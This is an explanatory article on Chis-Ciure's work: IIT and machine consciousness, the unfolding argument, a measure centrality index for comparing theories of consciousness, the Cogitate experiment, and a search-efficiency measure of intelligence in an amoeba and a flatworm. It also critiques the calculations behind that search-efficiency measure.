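Ellia and Chis-Ciure's conclusion about conventional computers therefore still holds, but their description of the hardware is too simple. Tononi and Koch had already predicted that a computer would break up into many small systems with low Φ. According to IIT, these small systems have minimal experience, whereas a purely feed-forward system has none. Tononi and Boly play down this difference by comparing the small systems' experience to a temperature of −270 °C, which is above absolute zero but not meaningfully warm.

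The correction also affects how confident we can be about real chips. If signals only ever run forward, a wiring diagram is enough to show that Φ is zero. If there are loops, someone has to calculate Φ, which is impossible in practice for a processor with billions of transistors. Findlay and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a design that can be enlarged to simulate any system. Their analysis supports their claim that, under IIT, no behaviour or computation guarantees consciousness. But they don't measure Φ in the chips that run today's AI, whose designs differ from the one they studied. Ellia and Chis-Ciure close by saying that IIT is "agnostic" about any specific system until someone has analysed it, which is more defensible than their flat statement about current chips.

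Tononi and Boly apply the theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They write that a typical model is purely feed-forward and that its units are virtual, because a computer simulates them. The second point matters more, since a chatbot does feed each word it produces back into the model. If only hardware counts, the same model could run on a conscious machine and on an unconscious one, and we couldn't tell the two machines apart by studying the model alone.

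### Neuromorphic hardware

A neuromorphic chip has physical circuits that imitate neurons and their connections. Ellia and Chis-Ciure write that a silicon chip of this type would be conscious if its feedback connections satisfied IIT's postulates. Feedback alone is not enough, because the 117-unit computer also has it but does not satisfy the postulates.

Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer and analyse it while it simulates another system. They think the computer might have hardly any causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to that of the simulated system, or a structure that resembles it. Neuromorphic designs lack the bottlenecks that break up a conventional computer, so high integration is more likely. But those bottlenecks also allowed shortcuts in the earlier calculation, so the new analysis will be much harder.

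Feinberg and Mallatt are more sceptical of machines. In 2013 they considered the objection that computers can map sensory signals, as brains do, without being conscious. They replied that the brain has a unique architecture in which different levels communicate in both directions. This reply wouldn't rule out consciousness in a chip with the same architecture, so their case against machines depends mainly on their requirement that a conscious thing be alive.

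Feinberg denies outright that a machine could be conscious. Mallatt told Ellia and Chis-Ciure that he would allow one exception, for a machine far more advanced than today's and as complex as living things. It would have to combine many senses, move about independently, find its own power, and survive and reproduce in nature. He doesn't expect anyone to build one in the foreseeable future. Such a machine would be nearly alive, so Mallatt's view remains close to Feinberg's.

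Ellia and Chis-Ciure suggest that this disagreement could one day help scientists choose between the theories, but it is hard to see how it could do so directly. If engineers built a chip that satisfied IIT's postulates but wasn't alive, the theories would disagree about whether it was conscious, and the chip's own claims wouldn't settle the question because neither theory treats behaviour as proof. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes a similar point about IIT's dispute with functionalism, and concludes that the answer will depend on which theory better explains consciousness in humans.

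### Functionalism and the unfolding argument

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. In a well-known thought experiment that supports their view, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she sees and feels as before. If the parts run on conventional chips, IIT implies that most of her experience disappears at some stage, even though she never reports the loss.

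In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on this case to criticise the claim that human-level AI on conventional hardware could not be conscious. He also finds tensions in how IIT treats self-knowledge, though he neither rejects the theory nor defends functionalism in particular. A supporter of IIT can accept that the woman's reports would become false. But IIT's developers use people's reports to test the theory, so they need to explain why reports are trustworthy in ordinary cases.

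In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turn this difficulty into a dilemma. If a network with loops runs for ten steps, one can "unfold" it into a network without loops by making ten copies of its units, one for each step, and connecting each copy only to the next.

1. The looped network and the unfolded one give the same output for every input.
2. IIT implies that the looped network may be conscious and the unfolded one cannot be.
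3. Scientists learn about a subject's experience from what the subject says and does, which is the same in both cases.
4. If those reports are reliable, IIT is wrong about the unfolded network. If they are not, no experiment can test what IIT implies about either network.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are "either false or outside the realm of science".

Tononi and Boly reply that IIT's developers used the same mathematical result in 2014 to argue that systems can behave identically without having the same experience. They think the unfolding argument assumes functionalism by defining consciousness in terms of behaviour. This reply misses part of the argument, which relies only on the weaker claim that scientists get their evidence about consciousness through behaviour.

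Marshall and colleagues' account of IIT's method suggests a better reply. Researchers first test the theory in healthy adults, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and only then extend it to machines. For example, IIT predicts that experience depends mainly on regions at the back of the cortex rather than on frontal regions that control planning, and researchers can test this without comparing anyone to an unfolded duplicate. However, a region's wiring and function usually go together in the brain, so a successful test might not show which of the two matters in a machine.

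In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) compare paired systems that have the same outputs, like the tollbooth counters, and also go through matching sequences of internal states. They ask what the system with positive Φ experiences that the other does not, and argue that a measure of consciousness should treat the two alike. Albantakis and colleagues answer that a sequence of states doesn't reveal all of a system's causal structure. To find the rest, one has to intervene on different parts and see what changes.

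### His own view

Chis-Ciure does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks any current AI system is conscious. He and Ellia set out to describe the two theories from "a neutral perspective", so the 2022 paper's conclusion about computers reflects IIT rather than his own view. His defence of IIT a year earlier suggests he was sympathetic to that conclusion, but he has worked with several other approaches since.

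In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin wrote that we should take seriously the possibility of consciousness outside brains, referring to living tissue. They point out that, unlike the brain's left hemisphere, most of the body can't use language to persuade us that it has an inner perspective. The implications for AI depend on which features consciousness tracks. If it tracks the molecular mechanisms of cells, chatbots wouldn't qualify, because they have none. If it tracks behaviour or patterns of information processing, some AI systems might. Chis-Ciure and Levin don't choose between these possibilities.

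The people he has worked for disagree about whether machines could be conscious. Tononi and Seth published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (2026) in *Nature* with the philosopher Ned Block. Chis-Ciure was not a co-author. Chalmers has been more open to the possibility of conscious AI. According to *AI and Consciousness*, he argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that it would arrive within a decade.

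## How does he propose to compare theories of consciousness and measure intelligence?

Experiments have rarely settled disputes between theories of consciousness, partly because supporters of each theory tend to choose methods that favour it. Chis-Ciure and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that a study's methods alone were often enough to predict which theory it would support. Their 2024 article proposes a way to work out beforehand how much a result would matter to each theory. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin proposed a measure of intelligence that applies to organisms with and without brains.

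### The measure centrality index

A failed prediction seldom refutes a theory outright, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the brain, the equipment and the analysis, and a theorist can blame one of those instead. The measure centrality index ranks measures by how much failed predictions based on them would weaken a theory.

| Rank | What a failed prediction would mean |
|---|---|
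| Core | The theory's foundations are in doubt, and its supporters may need a new framework. |
| Mantle | The theory may need substantial revision, but its basic framework can survive. |
| Peripheral | Small adjustments are enough. |
| Orthogonal | Nothing changes, because the measure lies outside the theory. |

Chis-Ciure and colleagues tried the index on IIT, the global neuronal workspace theory and Northoff's temporospatial theory. They first reviewed the literature to find which measures researchers use for each theory. The review included 107 references for IIT, 94 for the workspace theory and 63 for the temporospatial theory.

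According to the workspace theory, many specialised networks in the brain process information at the same time, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcast it to the other networks. The broadcast starts with "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining surge of activity. Supporters link ignition to the P3b, an electrical wave that appears roughly 300–600 milliseconds after a stimulus. Critics think the P3b reflects later processes, such as making a decision about what one saw.

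Northoff's theory starts from the activity that goes on in the brain before any stimulus arrives. It describes four mechanisms:

- **Nestedness:** short patterns of activity sit inside longer ones with a similar form.
- **Alignment:** the brain's rhythms adjust to those of the body and the surroundings.
- **Expansion:** a stimulus interacts with ongoing activity, which helps determine whether it becomes conscious.
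- **Globalisation:** the resulting activity spreads and becomes available for thought and action.

The same measure can rank differently in different theories. The autocorrelation window, for example, measures how long a brain signal continues to resemble its recent past. Northoff thinks consciousness needs a balance of long and short windows, so the measure is core to his theory. Chis-Ciure and colleagues infer that the other two theories would link consciousness to longer windows, but they consider the measure probably peripheral to both. An experiment on these windows would therefore put Northoff's theory at much greater risk than the other two.

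### Lempel-Ziv complexity

A more balanced test uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress. An analyst turns a brain recording into a string of zeros and ones, for instance by marking whether the signal is above or below its average at each moment. An algorithm then counts the new patterns in the string. The string 0101010101 is simple because it is "01" five times, while an irregular string of the same length takes longer to describe.

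IIT researchers already use this measure to score the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, and they treat the score as one proxy for Φ. Chis-Ciure and colleagues place the measure roughly in the mantle of all three theories. It comes closest to the core in IIT, but it reflects only two of that theory's postulates, information and integration.

The three theories seem to make different predictions about how complexity changes when someone consciously perceives a stimulus. Chis-Ciure and colleagues read IIT as predicting that complexity rises within 300 milliseconds, and the workspace theory as predicting a later rise, at around the time of the P3b. The temporospatial theory predicts that complexity falls early, below its level before the stimulus. One study of electrical brain activity found a fall, but it remained unknown whether this was related to what people consciously perceived.

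These predictions conflict less than they seem to. The studies behind the predicted rise measured complexity only after the pulse, so they can't show whether it rose or fell. If complexity dropped from 0.6 to 0.5 after a stimulus in awake people and from 0.3 to 0.2 in deeply asleep people, it would still be higher in the conscious group, as IIT's supporters expect, but it would also have fallen, as Northoff expects. To separate the theories, researchers would have to compare stimuli that people consciously perceive with ones they don't, and record at least 500–1,000 milliseconds of activity before each stimulus. Chis-Ciure and colleagues recommend this kind of design.

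### Why brain location is a poor test

In IIT, the key region for consciousness is the back of the cortex, and in the workspace theory it is the prefrontal cortex. Northoff thinks that consciousness depends on how activity is organised across the whole brain, and that each region matters only as part of this pattern.

Evidence that prefrontal activity accompanies consciousness would support the workspace theory, but Northoff could treat that activity as one part of the brain-wide pattern, and could say the same about activity at the back of the brain. Chis-Ciure and colleagues therefore rank activity in these regions as mantle for IIT and the workspace theory, but as peripheral or even orthogonal for the temporospatial theory. Location can still help to decide between IIT and the workspace theory, because their supporters directly disagree about it.

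### Who decides the ranks?

Three people assigned the ranks using their own judgement, and one of them created one of the theories. They chose these theories partly because they knew them well, which helps with the details but doesn't remove the risk of bias. Their judgements also shift within the article. They call prefrontal activation a "core" hypothesis of the workspace theory but rank it as a mantle measure, and they describe the autocorrelation window as "at best" peripheral for IIT in one place and "at best" mantle in another.

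They propose that a theory's supporters suggest the ranks and that outside experts then review them. To resolve disagreements, the group could use the Delphi method, answering anonymous surveys over several rounds to try to reach agreement. Expert panels would review the ranks regularly, using Bayesian reasoning to adjust their confidence in each one as evidence comes in.

Such updating could make a theory harder to refute. In the article's example, a measure drops from mantle to peripheral after experiments contradict a prediction and the theory changes. If theorists can lower ranks freely, they can declare any prediction unimportant once it has failed. Chis-Ciure and colleagues want theorists to register their predictions and measures before an experiment. For the index to work, theorists would have to register the ranks too.

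It would also help to know how often independent judges agree on the ranks, but Chis-Ciure and colleagues report no such figure. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) separately coded the positions of 12 accounts of consciousness on ten kinds of measurement, and agreed on 115 of 120 entries. They caution that this shows only internal consistency, since both coders were authors of the study.

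Agreement on the ranks would not solve a problem that *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) calls "conceptual bleed". Theorists use the same words, including "consciousness", for different things, which affects how they interpret the data. For example, a workspace theorist who equates consciousness with the availability of information may not accept evidence that an IIT theorist considers decisive.

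### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium, which Melloni helped lead, ran the largest direct test of IIT and the workspace theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

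The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients.

| What the researchers tested | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | The back of the cortex revealed both the category and the orientation of images. Adding prefrontal data didn't help. Both results fit the theory. | Prefrontal activity revealed whether someone saw a face or an object, but revealed little or nothing about orientation. |
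| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as predicted, but information about orientation faded. | Prefrontal activity surged when an image appeared. None of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pattern of a second surge when it disappeared. |
| Which areas synchronise? | The predicted lasting synchronisation within the back of the cortex did not appear. | The planned analysis found no support. A second method found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas at the predicted time. |

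Both theories passed some tests and failed others that their supporters had agreed were important. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second surge, because the electrodes detected the first surge in the prefrontal cortex and responses to disappearing images elsewhere. But the experiment didn't test Φ or the workspace's computations directly, so supporters of either theory could keep its central idea and change their view of where or how the brain produces consciousness.

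The consortium also weighted its predictions by how central they were. For example, it treated the test of where brain activity reveals an image as non-critical for IIT, because the theory concerns the information a system has for itself, which can differ from what an observer can extract. The index can't be used to judge how serious the two main failures were, because Chis-Ciure and colleagues ranked neither synchronisation at the back of the cortex nor the surge when an image disappears. They also published the index after the first Cogitate results came out in 2023, so their ranks were not a blind forecast.

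Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point to another limit of such tests. Some other theories also predict prefrontal involvement, and others predict activity at the back of the cortex, so one result can count for or against several theories at once, even when the measure is central to one of them.

Nobody appears to have applied the index to a new experiment or a fourth theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes it as a guide to choosing comparisons more than a way of making them, and suggests combining it with a method that counts the validated evidence for each theory. Direct tests have continued. Bernstein Network's *Rethinking consciousness* (2025) reported that the consortium was finalising a second experiment, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*,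 which describes tests in monkeys and mice.

### Search efficiency

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether cells and other living things without neurons can think. Chis-Ciure and Levin try to make progress by measuring how efficiently an organism solves a problem, which is a narrower question than whether it thinks. They build on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence who described problem-solving as a search through possible states. A chess player, for example, searches through positions, using legal moves to get from one to the next.

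Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem space with five elements, which they apply to a crawling amoeba and a regenerating flatworm.

| Element | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in | About 500 patches of its outer layer | Cell densities and voltages along the body |
| Operators | The moves from one state to another | Pushing out temporary "feet" | Cells dividing, migrating and specialising |
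| Constraints | The moves that are impossible | Those that would tear its membrane | Those that break the rules for placing heads and tails |
| Evaluation | How good a state is | Energy used per distance | Closeness to the normal body shape |
| Horizon | How far ahead the search extends | About 0.3 seconds | About 6 hours |

Search efficiency, *K*, compares the organism's cost with that of a random search through the same space:

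*K* = log₁₀ (average cost of a random search ÷ average cost to the organism)

If a lock has 1,000 combinations, someone who picks one at random each time, and may repeat earlier ones, needs 1,000 tries on average. Someone who opens it in 10 tries is 100 times more efficient, so *K* is 2. A *K* of 0 means no better than chance, and each extra point means another tenfold gain in efficiency. If a problem has independent stages and the gains multiply, the scores add, so a tenfold gain followed by a hundredfold gain gives a *K* of 3.

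### An amoeba and a flatworm

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* finds food by following a chemical trail. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. From measurements of cells wandering without a trail, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000–20,000 seconds. They put the time with a trail at 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150–200 times more efficient than chance and *K* is about 2.2–2.3. A different standard formula for random walks would halve the estimated random-walk time and lower *K* by 0.3.

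The 100-second figure looks too short, however. According to the article, the amoeba extends a foot of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each extension moved the cell forward by that full distance, the journey would take about 500 seconds and *K* would be about 1.5. The amoeba would still easily beat chance, but by a factor of 30 or 40.

The second example comes from an experiment on the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. When researchers kept the worms in barium chloride, which disrupts electrical signalling between cells, about 83% lost their heads within three days. By day 37, the worms had grown complete new heads that tolerated barium. They lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so the change wasn't a permanent genetic one. About 2,700 gene transcripts, the working copies that cells make of genes, differed in abundance between the tolerant heads and normal ones.

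To estimate how long a random search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm must change exactly ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, which gives a *K* of about 21.

The article's abstract describes the organisms as "two-hundred- to sextillion-fold" more efficient than chance. On the logarithmic scale, that is a range from 2.3 to 21. (The text also mentions a "ten-billion-fold" saving for the flatworm, which would make *K* only 10 and contradicts the article's own calculation.)

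### Is a random walk a fair baseline?

Chis-Ciure and Levin chose random search as the baseline because it doesn't assume that human or animal intelligence is the standard. They accept that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning this baseline, and they see it as a strength that researchers have to state their assumptions. For the flatworm, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of genes, so the table repeats their calculation with different numbers.

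| Genes that must change | Time for a random search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

If changing the right two genes were enough, the worms would do hardly better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin call ten changes a conservative number, and they leave out many other ways cells could respond. But they cite no experiment showing that the worms need ten. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million worked, *K* would fall by 6.

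The comparison between the two organisms is weaker still. The amoeba's baseline comes from the measured movement of real cells, while the flatworm's comes from counting hypothetical combinations of genes. Yet the article describes the states in the flatworm's problem space as cell densities and voltages, not combinations of genes. The scores of 2 and 21 therefore don't show that a flatworm is more intelligent than an amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that a score only has meaning relative to a particular problem space, which should discourage such rankings, but they also hope to compare very different organisms on one scale.

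A simple mechanism can also score high. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl far faster than random jolts would move it there, but few people would call it intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin take their idea of intelligence from William James, who emphasised reaching the same goal by different means when circumstances change. *K* doesn't measure this flexibility unless researchers also put obstacles in the organism's way and see whether it gets around them. A second baseline would also help, such as a rule that always follows the strongest chemical signal. If the amoeba did no better than that rule, its score would mostly reflect how useful the chemical trail is.

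### The dispute over cognition without neurons

The philosopher Fred Adams argues that biologists change the meaning of words such as "memory" and "decision" when they apply them to cells. He thinks real cognition needs representations, internal states that are about something. These states must be able to be wrong and to present a thing in one way rather than another. For example, a person can want to meet a book's author without wanting to meet their neighbour, even if the author is the neighbour.

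Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have basic versions of these features. Researchers can alter the electrical pattern in a normal one-headed worm so that it grows two heads if it is later cut. The pattern therefore doesn't just reflect the worm's current body, and Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret it as a memory of the body to build after an injury. They add that errors in such processes can produce abnormal bodies. The experiment is good evidence that the worm stores something that guides its growth. It is less clear that the pattern presents the body in one way rather than another, as Adams requires, and a critic could call it a switch.

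Carrie Figdor, also a philosopher, objects that biologists identify traits partly by their evolutionary history and physical basis. A bird's wing and an insect's wing both allow flight, but they evolved separately. Likewise, she argues, researchers can't assume that a cell and an animal share a cognitive ability just because they do similar things. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that researchers should treat cognitive terms as tools and judge them by the discoveries they lead to. They also tie their models to specific mechanisms and define the resources used in physical units such as energy, though both of their calculations use time. This makes the comparisons more precise, but a useful shared description doesn't prove that two organisms have the same trait.

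Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning by association, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food at the sound of a bell. They found that claims about single-celled organisms had clear limits and that some results didn't replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction and agree that such experiments are difficult, but reply that no sharp line separates simple learning from cognition and that other evidence gives reason for optimism. *K* avoids these problems because it can score an organism that never learns. For the same reason, a high score can't support the disputed claims about learning.

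The authors concede that *K* isn't automatically a measure of cognition in Adams's demanding sense, but they end by asking what cognition is if not what they have measured. There may be no agreed answer. Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that cognitive science can't currently identify a feature that all and only cognitive processes share. Even without an agreed answer, *K* could still be useful as a measure of how well organisms solve particular problems.

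*K* does not measure consciousness, which under IIT can differ between systems that behave identically, like the tollbooth counters. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) nevertheless cites the article among works supporting the view that cognition, intelligence and consciousness all "exist on a continuum", a broader claim than the article's calculations support.
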